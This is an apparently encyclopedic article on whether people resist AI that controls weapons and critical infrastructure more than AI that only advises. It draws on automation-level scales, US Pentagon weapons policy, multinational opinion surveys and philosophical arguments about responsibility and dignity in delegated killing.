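# Resistance to AI control of military systems and critical infrastructure, compared with AI used for advice

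## Advice, supervised action and delegated control

Artificial intelligence (AI) has two broad roles in defence and critical infrastructure (the power, water, transport and communications systems whose failure would seriously harm a society). In an advisory role, AI produces information or a recommendation, and a person decides whether to act on it. Examples include software that ranks possible targets for an officer and a program that forecasts the next day's electricity demand for a grid controller. Under delegated control, AI has the authority to control a weapon, a military force or a physical plant without a person approving each action, for example by firing the weapon or opening a circuit breaker.

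Many people expect the public, soldiers and engineers to accept AI that advises and resist AI that acts. This expectation matters more now that general-purpose models have entered military work. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets. The expectation is hard to test without a clear line between advising and acting, because many systems are close to that line and some can cross it with a change of settings.

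### Four functions and ten levels

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the standard account in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They split any task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has a level of automation for each function instead of a single overall level. A homing missile carries out an attack automatically after a pilot has chosen the target. A power company may do the reverse, using software to choose the best switching plan and sending a crew to throw the switches.

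For the choosing function, the three authors used a ten-step scale that goes back to 1970s work by Sheridan and William Verplank. *Automation*, a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, describes the ten steps in plain words. Here are the steps applied to an artillery unit hunting a missile launcher among parked vehicles, and to a control room that must reroute power after a line overloads.

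| Level | What the machine does | Choosing a target | Rerouting power | The person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Officer studies the images and picks a vehicle | Controller studies the flows and picks the switches | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists every vehicle in view | Lists every workable switching plan | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Shows three likely launchers | Shows three plans | In the loop |
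| 4 | Suggests one | Marks one vehicle | Recommends one plan | In the loop |
| 5 | Acts on approval | Fires when the officer agrees | Switches when the controller agrees | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Fires after a countdown unless the officer cancels | Switches after a countdown unless the controller cancels | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | Fires and reports the strike | Switches and reports the new route | On the loop if there is time to intervene |
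| 8 | Acts, reports if asked | Fires; the officer must ask | Switches; the controller must ask | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, reports if it sees a need | Fires; may report | Switches; may report | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts alone | Fires without a report | Switches without a report | Out of the loop |

From level 6 upward, the action goes ahead if the person does nothing, whereas up to level 5 it does not. Advisory use therefore ends at level 5 and delegated control begins at level 6. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much the machine narrows the options. This filtering also influences the decision, because if the real launcher is missing from the shortlist at level 3, the officer will probably never consider it.

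Critics object that the ladder treats control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the machine gains the person must lose. This assumption is often wrong. A controller who picks a route and lets software throw forty switches in the right order does less of the work but has more control over the result. The four functions help describe such cases because they allow the execution to be heavily automated while a person still makes the decisions.

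### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually reduce the ten steps to three positions. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop watches and can veto actions. A human out of the loop has no real-time role. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force while overseen by an operator who can override them.

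Level 7 shows the limits of this shorthand, because the same level of automation can leave one person supervising and another merely informed. A grid controller who hears of a switching action a second later can often reverse it, but an artillery officer who hears of a strike a second later cannot.

The loop terms describe a person's role in controlling a machine, whether or not the machine uses AI. A landmine has no AI, yet it leaves people about as far out of the loop as a weapon can. A chatbot that drafts a list of targets is AI with no authority over any weapon. DiNapoli also distinguishes autonomy from AI, treating autonomy as a capability and AI as something that enables it, but then uses the words more or less interchangeably, as much of the debate does.

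### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The most influential official definitions are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), a policy first issued in 2012. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. Operator-supervised weapons still count as autonomous, even though a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

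A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and prioritize potential targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A missile that an officer sends against a column of tanks on a ridge is therefore semi-autonomous. If the officer sends it to destroy any tanks of that model it encounters, it is autonomous, even though a human gave the order in both cases.

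The directive contains no general rule that a human must be in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing such a requirement. A defence official repeated the mistake in June 2026, telling NOTUS that under the directive an operator had always been in the loop.

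US policy requires that a weapon's design leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy's glossary doesn't define that phrase, but the surrounding rules suggest some of its meaning. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request more input. So the judgment can come before launch, when someone decides where, when and against what to use the weapon. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, noted in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023) that the wording had survived the update unchanged and was a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) treats the unchanged wording as a missed chance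 to clear up an ambiguity. Both have a point. One flexible phrase can cover a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles and a drone that hunts people in a town, which call for different amounts of judgment, but it gives an outsider very little to check a given weapon against.

Analysts disagree about whether these definitions still fit AI. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people apply the definition to the drone or missile, although the choice of target is moving into software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. They would extend the definition to any agent, in a munition or running as software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't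 Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the term has no settled meaning and that people confuse related labels, but favours tightening the existing text. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 edition, also favoured tightening the text and saw no need for a broad rewrite. It raised concerns about newer terms, such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems", that nobody had defined.

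Bondar and Mande argue persuasively that the directive should cover software that sends orders straight to weapons, since software makes the choice whether it runs on the missile or on a server. They go too far in extending the directive to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. A program that only ranks targets for an officer can lead to a kill, so their reading would erase the difference between advising and acting. They also use "autonomous" inconsistently in their CSIS paper, writing first that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon had a separate reason to revisit the wording in 2026, a presidential order for an update within 90 days (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

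### Control in plants and networks

People who run power stations, waterworks and railways use the term "operational technology" for the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment. This covers the sensors, the controllers that read them, and the valves, motors and breakers that the controllers operate. In closed-loop control, the system repeatedly measures a process, compares the reading with a desired value and adjusts the equipment, with no person between measurement and action. A thermostat controls a boiler this way, and the governor on a steam turbine lets in more steam when the grid's frequency falls. The "loop" is the circuit of measurement and correction, so closing it takes the person out, which can confuse readers who know the term from the military debate.

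The advisory counterpart is open-loop operation, in which software calculates better settings and an operator enters or ignores them. The same program can often run in either mode. Protection systems, at the far end of the range, automatically disconnect or shut down plant when a measured limit is passed, often within a fraction of a second, before anyone could read the alarm. None of this needs AI. An engineer chose the limit and can say beforehand what the device will do when the current exceeds it. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data and may respond to an unusual state of the grid in a way that nobody specified. An operator who trusts the protection device but refuses the model is objecting to the model's unpredictability, and may not object to automatic action.

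### Two hard cases

A system that carries out its recommended action unless someone objects within 30 seconds is at level 6, and so counts as delegated control, because the action goes ahead even if the operator is distracted, unsure or out of the room. Its makers might well present it as a recommendation with a human check. The veto's usefulness depends on the operator's workload. Thirty seconds may be enough to examine one target closely, but if twenty arrive together, the operator has only a second and a half for each.

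In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, arguing that an operator with less time can become a rubber stamp. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. A minimum window gives the operator time to think, but whether they are approving the attack or merely failing to prevent it depends on whether silence counts as consent.

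The opposite difficulty arises with an adviser whose advice people always follow. The officer or controller formally decides, but the outcomes are the ones the machine recommended. Nobody can tell from a log of a thousand recommendations and a thousand approvals whether the advice was excellent and the operator checked it every time, or whether the operator stopped checking long ago out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to doubt. Planting errors in the advice is the way to find out. An operator who catches them is still deciding, whatever the approval rate. If the errors go through, the system is close to controlling the outcome, even though its formal role is only to advise.

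Classifying systems by formal authority makes sense because that is what rules regulate and what pollsters can describe in a sentence. But people may then oppose a system for its label rather than its effects. A public that rejects autonomous weapons but accepts targeting software could end up with much the same strikes as the weapons would have carried out.

### What counts as resistance

Resistance takes four forms, which do not necessarily rise and fall together. The first is public disapproval, which people can express to pollsters without consequence to themselves. The second is professional reluctance among the officers, pilots and controllers who would work with the system, which they show by overriding it, ignoring it or switching it off. The third is organisational rules that set limits on automation in advance. The fourth is outright refusal by companies and states, as when a supplier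 will not sell its model for a certain use or a government will not buy a certain weapon.

Organisational rules offer the clearest examples of a line between advice and control. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard recommends that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option (level 4), which excludes even a machine that acts only after a person approves. At the Department of Defense, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, while semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. The department also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people. Similarly, under the FAA standard, automation should not be able to overrule its user unless the user has no time to decide.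 Both institutions restrict delegated control but allow more of it when a human decision would come too late.

To show that people resist AI control more than AI advice, a study has to change only the machine's authority and hold the task, the stakes and the machine's reliability constant. A poll that finds heavy opposition to "killer robots" and little to AI weather forecasts does not show this, because the task and the stakes differ too. A better poll would describe the same targeting system to everyone, tell half of them that it recommends and the other half that it fires, and compare the answers. For professionals, the equivalent is to compare how often they override or disable the same tool in its advisory and automatic modes. For rules and refusals, the equivalent is to find an organisation that permits a function as advice but forbids it or adds requirements when the AI has control.

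Comparing the two sectors requires measuring how much more people oppose AI control than AI advice in each. For example, 70 percent of people might oppose an AI that fires weapons and 50 percent one that recommends targets, while 40 percent might oppose an AI that reroutes power and 20 percent one that recommends the route. Opposition is higher in defence for both uses, but the extra opposition to control is 20 points in each sector. Such figures would mean that people dislike AI in war more than AI in the grid, but that delegation bothers them equally in both. Equal opposition to advice and control would count against the idea that people object to delegation itself. So would a gap that closed once people learned that the machine made fewer mistakes than the person it replaced, because their objection would then have been to errors.

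## Public opinion on AI that advises and AI that acts

Polls have shown for years that most people oppose autonomous weapons. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, cite Ipsos surveys in which about 61 percent of respondents worldwide opposed them, and an earlier American survey that found 55 percent opposed. But these polls asked about weapons that choose their own targets, not about software that helps a person choose, so they can't show how much of the opposition is to delegating that choice. Some of it is probably opposition to weapons in general, since someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, whatever they think of autonomy. Horowitz made this point in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva.

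### Six military uses in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that asked about both advice and control. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults online between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involve lethal force and three do not, and the AI's authority increases within each set. The averages below give each country equal weight.

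| Use of AI | Lethal | Average rating | Lowest country | Highest country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | No | 5.27 | Finland, 5.04 | China, 5.50 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | No | 5.15 | UK, 4.94 | China, 5.47 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 5.10 | UK, 4.71 | China, 5.52 |
| Identifies potential targets for future air strikes | Yes | 5.05 | UK, 4.67 | China, 5.41 |
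| Suggests attack options during combat | Yes | 4.92 | UK, 4.45 | China, 5.40 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 4.51 | UK, 3.89 | Taiwan, 5.06 |

People rated the three non-lethal uses about the same. Support was only 0.17 points lower for controlling the jamming drones than for analysing satellite images, and Chinese respondents rated the drones slightly higher. Among the lethal uses, support fell by 0.54 points from identifying targets to destroying enemy units automatically, and most of that drop came between AI that suggests attacks and AI that carries them out. The autonomous lethal system had the lowest rating in all nine countries, and in each of them automation reduced support more for the lethal uses than for the non-lethal ones.

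People object more to AI that kills on its own than to AI that helps others kill, but the difference is modest. It is 0.54 points, a little under a third of the typical standard deviation within a country for answers about the autonomous system. The difference was largest in the UK (0.78 points) and Germany (0.77) and smallest in Taiwan (0.32) and Spain (0.35). Comparisons between countries are approximate because people in different places may use the same scale differently.

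Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. The UK average for the autonomous lethal system was 3.89, so British respondents were slightly against it on average, whereas a midpoint of 3.5 would put them slightly in favour. Respondents in the other eight countries were slightly or moderately in favour on average. Of these, Germany was closest to neutral at 4.15.

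These averages probably overstate support somewhat, because they leave out people who gave no rating. The share of respondents who chose "cannot assess" for the military questions ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France. People with stronger principled objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to leave all six uses unrated.

The survey is also an imperfect test because it varies more than the machine's authority. Reading satellite images and jamming radios are different tasks, as are picking targets for a future air strike and defending a battlefield. Jungherr and colleagues label the middle use in each set "human-in-the-loop", but an AI that recommends evacuation routes or suggests attacks is still only advising, so four of the six uses are advisory. Only the description of the lethal autonomous system says that it works "without human intervention", so some respondents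 may have imagined an operator watching over the jamming drones. That would help to explain why automation seemed to matter so little there.

Another feature of the wording probably has the opposite effect, because the lethal autonomous system is described as a defence system that attacks enemy units on a battlefield. That is about as favourable a setting as an autonomous weapon could have, and a drone that hunted suspects in a city would probably have scored lower.

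### Which attitudes predict support

Jungherr and colleagues used a regression to test which attitudes predicted support for the six military uses of AI taken together. The strongest predictor was how much people thought AI would benefit society. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support, with the other attitudes, age, gender and education held constant. Each extra point of hawkishness, meaning acceptance of military force, was associated with 0.17 points more. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support (−0.01).

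That last figure is close to zero partly because the index averages six very different uses. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill has no obvious reason to object to AI that reads satellite images. The researchers therefore ran an unplanned analysis of the autonomous lethal system alone. Respondents whose principled opposition was one standard deviation higher rated that system 0.17 points lower. Even for this system, general views of AI mattered more. Respondents who perceived one standard deviation more benefit from AI rated the system 0.74 points higher.

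Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues offer two possible explanations but note that a single survey can't separate them. These people may think that their country must not leave a dangerous technology to its rivals. Or they may see AI as powerful in every respect, and so rate both its risks and its military usefulness highly.

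Support for military AI varied much less with nationality than with individual attitudes. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation, although the nine countries included ones as different as China and Finland. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia tended to support military AI more, but this was not the case in the other five countries.

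### Principles and particular cases

In seven of the nine countries, average agreement with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was above 6 out of 7. Yet in six of those seven, the average rating of the autonomous lethal system was above neutral. In Spain, average agreement with the principle was 6.09, but the system that violates it still received an average rating of 4.87. Respondents may have had civilians in mind when they read the principle and enemy soldiers when they read about the system, or they may have assumed that someone would still be in charge of it. A pollster can therefore report strong opposition or mild approval for much the same machine, depending on the question.

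This is a reason to treat one US poll result with caution. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of the company's AI. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 percent wanted a person to "always make the final decision before any use of lethal force", including 81 percent of both Democrats and Republicans.

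The question doesn't mention any drawback of keeping a human in charge, such as a slower defence or more mistakes. The published results also don't include a matching question about AI that only recommends targets, so they can't show whether people view advice and control differently. The poll also suggests unease about AI in general rather than about weapons in particular. Between 53 and 56 percent of respondents were "very concerned" about each of six possibilities, which included weapons that fire without human involvement, mass surveillance and AI-generated misinformation.

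Answers to policy questions varied more. Twenty-one percent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49 percent wanted research without deployment, and 13 percent opposed even research. Three-quarters said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Because the statement includes "yet," someone can agree with it and still accept an autonomous weapon once it works well enough.

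People may also make exceptions when there is little time to decide. In 2023 and 2024, Lone Star Analysis, a company that paid for its own polling, asked 6,100 people in Japan, Germany, the UK and the US about hypothetical missile attacks. Its paper *The Citizen's View of "Meaningful Human Control"* reports that respondents accepted computer assistance more readily than computer autonomy, and were more willing to accept unsupervised computer control in self-defence. When they had to choose one policy for every scenario, their most common choice was for people to guide the computer but let it make fast decisions alone.

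Lone Star publishes few percentages and little of its question wording, so its result is weak evidence. The result is still plausible, and it matches the exceptions for urgent cases in the FAA standard and the Pentagon's directive. It is hard to reconcile with the 79 percent of Americans who want a human to make the final decision every time, though many of them may not have been thinking about a missile that will arrive in seconds.

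### Errors, responsibility and dignity

Experiments are better than ordinary polls at separating people's reasons for their views, because researchers can randomly assign people to versions of a story that differ in one detail. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did this with 999 US adults in June 2022. In their story, a commander in a United Nations-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria wants to strike a suspected training camp near civilians. The commander can use a remote-controlled drone, where a human pilot picks the target, or an autonomous drone, where software picks it. Respondents said which drone they preferred.

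When the story gave no information about errors, only 7 percent of respondents chose the autonomous drone. In other versions, respondents read how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in past operations. When the two drones were equally accurate, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, which implies that roughly 13 percent chose it. When it was modestly more accurate, the odds rose about tenfold again, which implies roughly 60 percent. When it was much more accurate, the further increase was small and not statistically significant.

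A separate survey of 300 Americans helps explain the low starting point. Respondents read the same story without any error rates and guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 percent of the time and the piloted one about 37 percent. Many people who seem to reject autonomy may therefore be rejecting a weapon they believe is less accurate. However, people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, so beliefs about accuracy do not fully explain the preference.

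The 7 percent figure can't be compared directly with the ratings in the nine-country survey, although it seems to show much more opposition, because a forced choice shows which option people prefer and not how strongly. Almost everyone could pick the piloted drone and still consider the autonomous one acceptable. The experiment also didn't include an AI adviser, so it shows that people would rather have a human choose the target, but not how they would feel about a human choosing from a list that AI has drawn up.

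Rosendorf and colleagues also tested whether people object to autonomous drones because nobody would be held accountable for their mistakes. One group read that the two drones were equally accurate and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful civilian deaths. This made no significant difference to their choice, though they may have doubted that the military would punish anyone. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57 percent thought that legal accountability would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it.

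Concern about dignity had a limited effect on people's choices and views. A month after the experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the same people whether, for example, only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those who scored higher on these questions were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many seemed willing to set the concern aside when that drone was more accurate. In the survey of 1,037, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41 percent thought being killed by a computer program was less ethical. Some people evidently think it is wrong for a machine to make the decision, but not because it insults the victim's dignity.

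These findings differ from the reasons people give when asked directly. In the Ipsos polling that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, 66 percent of opponents said that autonomous weapons would cross a moral line, 53 percent that they would be unaccountable and 42 percent that they would be prone to technical failure. Yet in the experiment, information about errors changed opinion most. People may give moral reasons when nothing is at stake but change their minds when the option they find less morally objectionable kills more civilians. Sparing civilians is also a moral reason, so the change need not mean the original objection was insincere.

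People outside the United States also seem to care about errors. The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann ran a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks had a similar effect in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall, which is consistent with the nine-country survey.

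*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of delegation, because its three experiments with the US public varied how much autonomy the machine had. Moving from full human control to full machine control had little effect on how reliable people thought a system was. This is hard to reconcile with the error estimates of 55 and 37 percent. Asking people to estimate the accuracy of two drones side by side may have encouraged them to look for a difference.

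Greater autonomy reduced people's trust in one another. It also reduced how much they blamed the drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians. If the public blames operators less for what autonomous systems do, armed forces may face less pressure over individual mistakes just as they hand over more decisions to those systems. Public opinion would then be a weaker check on delegated control than the large majorities against it suggest.

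A theory by Horowitz and the political scientist Sarah Maxey, in *Morally opposed?* (2026), helps to sort these reactions. It distinguishes people by whether they hold their view as a moral conviction, and by whether they care about what autonomous weapons inherently are or what the weapons do. This gives four types of reasoning, which their earlier working paper, *Morally Opposed?* (2020), called moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology sceptic. Someone who feels that a machine should never kill reasons by moral instinct. Someone whose moral conviction is about saving civilians reasons by moral outcome, and might come to support a weapon that made fewer mistakes.

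In two national US surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, but that opponents had different reasons and some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. A large majority against autonomous weapons can therefore include both people who would never accept them and people who would accept better ones. Both groups give the same answer in a poll today, but a convincing safety record would change only the second group's answer. Such a record is much harder to gather than to describe in a survey, because the weapon must first be used and outsiders often can't establish whom a strike has killed.

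### Power, water and transport

Researchers have paid far less attention to public opinion on AI in critical infrastructure. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, including 29 on security, 26 on healthcare, 17 on education and 10 on autonomous vehicles. Its list of topics has no category for electricity, water or other utilities. The review searched for general phrases about AI and public attitudes, so it may have missed specialised work on energy, but few surveys seem to address the subject.

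Surveys about AI in critical infrastructure tend to ask about customer service. The Smart Energy Consumer Collaborative, an American group that studies electricity customers, surveyed 1,530 people for *Computing Consumer Interest in AI*. It found that 61 percent expected AI to be valuable for their electricity use, rising to 76 percent among people with experience of AI. Respondents also worried about privacy and accuracy. The services included notifications about power problems, which are advisory at most. Interest in such notifications does not show that people would let AI decide which neighbourhood loses power.

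There is more evidence on transport, but mainly on cars. Lone Star cites a survey by the American motoring organisation AAA in which only 9 percent of people said they would trust a fully self-driving car, while most drivers favoured automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. Lone Star takes this as a preference for AI that assists drivers over AI that replaces them, but automatic emergency braking applies the brakes without waiting for approval, so it is a form of delegated control rather than advice. Drivers seem willing to give a machine control in a brief, well-defined emergency but not for a whole journey. The same people might accept automatic circuit breakers but object to AI that runs the entire grid.

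*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of every use except weapons, and opposition to the military uses rose slightly between the two surveys. The surveys predate ChatGPT and covered only autonomous systems, so they do not show how much more willing people would have been to accept AI as an adviser.

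The researchers also suggested that people accept automation more easily when they already leave the task to someone else. Americans who used ride-sharing apps, and so were used to letting strangers drive them, were more positive about autonomous vehicles. However, Horowitz and colleagues found less evidence for this outside driving. People who leave surgery to surgeons and defence to the armed forces would not necessarily be content to leave either to a machine. If the idea did hold for infrastructure, automatic control of power and water should meet little public resistance, because most people already leave their supply to a utility.

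## Moral and legal objections to delegated force

Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that nobody can be held responsible for the deaths such weapons cause, that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, and that machines cannot make the judgments that the laws of war require. They direct these arguments at delegated control, but the arguments also apply to an AI adviser whose recommendations effectively decide who dies, and parts of them apply to AI control of a power grid.

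### Who answers for a death

The argument about responsibility began outside military ethics. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so nobody can hold them morally responsible or legally liable for its behaviour. In his view, society could either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

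Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the case against weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and signalled their surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to charge:

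1. A war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence the machine's choices without determining them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility implies that punishment is possible, and a machine cannot suffer.
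5. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to both respect and consequences. He argues that an army treats its enemies like vermin if nobody can be held responsible for killing them, and that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. War crimes trials would also be impossible without someone to hold responsible. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical.

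The third premise is the most doubtful. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible for artillery shells that miss their target, because the commander accepted that risk by firing. He thinks this reasoning fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, and he compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to bear full blame. But the comparison also supports his critics. An officer who sends armed children into a village takes a terrible risk with the villagers' lives, and few people would excuse him on the grounds that he did not control each shot.

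Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, turns this intuition into an argument about control. He says someone controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen in any of them without the order. A commander who sends out an armed drone does not control whether it bombs a particular column of surrendering soldiers, but he does control whether they face that risk, because it exists if he launches the drone and not otherwise. Himmelreich thinks this is enough to help make the commander responsible, provided he had a real choice. Responsibility in this sense may mean that he owes an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without being to blame, which gives the relatives someone to question even though it is less than a murder conviction.

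Armed forces already hold commanders responsible for events they did not direct. Lukas Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep in her cabin. He argues that delegating a task does not delegate responsibility for it, so any accountability gap results from an institution's choice or negligence. Nathan Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for what follows. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, distributes responsibility across the whole chain of command. On an account like his, the general who approved the weapon for cities, the officer who chose the street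 and the official who certified the software could share responsibility for a wrongful death.

These replies work better for discipline than for criminal law. In a 2013 United Nations report, Christof Heyns, then special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, pointed out that commanders are criminally liable for a subordinate when they knew or should have known of a planned crime and failed to prevent or punish it. A machine cannot form criminal intent, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Heyns suggested assigning responsibility before a weapon is used, splitting it among several people, recording and reviewing every lethal use, and relying more on the responsibility of states. If such measures worked, the gap would be a reason to put conditions on autonomous weapons rather than ban them. But when responsibility is split, people with a small share of the blame may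 feel little need to be careful.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject Sparrow's first premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015). They argue that respect for the people killed in war does not require an individual to be responsible for each death, and that the crucial moral question is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly.

Sparrow later narrowed the argument. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he suspected that it depended on a richer kind of autonomy than he assumed in that paper, and accepted that some planned weapons would probably have no agency. For those weapons, the comparison with artillery holds, and the commander is responsible.

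Sparrow noticed in 2007 that a version of the problem remains in advisory use, even though a person makes the decision. His example is a fighter pilot who relies on a display that labels aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong and the pilot has no other way to check, the pilot fires the missile but the label has in effect determined the target. Filler is stricter, comparing unquestioning trust in an algorithm to ordering fire on an unverified report. That comparison is fair to an officer who could have checked and did not, but an officer who had no way to check could be blamed despite having had little control.

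### Killing without understanding

Supporters of the dignity argument would reject even a machine that always chose lawful targets. They hold that nobody may take a life without recognising its value, and that a machine cannot recognise it because it does not understand what killing is. They conclude that letting a machine decide wrongs the person it kills, even an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot. Heyns called this an overriding consideration, arguing that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, no degree of technical competence can justify letting them. Human Rights Watch adds that algorithms dehumanise their targets by reducing them to data points.

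Peter Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has judged that particular use legitimate. He compares killing in war to a trial. In his view, even a program that matched judges' verdicts perfectly would be no substitute for a judge, because justice consists partly in one person weighing another's case.

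The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reviews several versions of the argument in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). Some hold that the killer has a duty to make a considered decision, and others that the victim loses any chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity. Heyns adds that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, whereas a machine designed to meet the legal minimum never will. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous violence also dehumanises the people who use such weapons and erodes their moral restraint.

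The usual reply is that soldiers have long killed people in war without understanding whom they were killing. A landmine understands nothing about the person who steps on it. An artillery crew may never see the people it shells, and a frightened soldier who fires at a movement in the dark has not weighed anyone's life. Sparrow's own example in *Robots and Respect* is an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who is there. If that officer can still respect the people he kills, perhaps a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can too, since the weapon is only his means of killing. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) goes further and calls the moral distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

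The comparison with mines partly supports the argument it is meant to rebut, because Heyns lists the lack of human judgment among the reasons for banning mines. The comparison with artillery is harder for the argument's supporters to dismiss, since few of them want to ban artillery. Sparrow answers that some means of killing express contempt whatever the killer intends. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no pain, but people regard it as a war crime because it shows disrespect. Convention partly determines what counts as disrespect, and Sparrow takes widespread hostility to killer robots as evidence that people already see their use as disrespectful.

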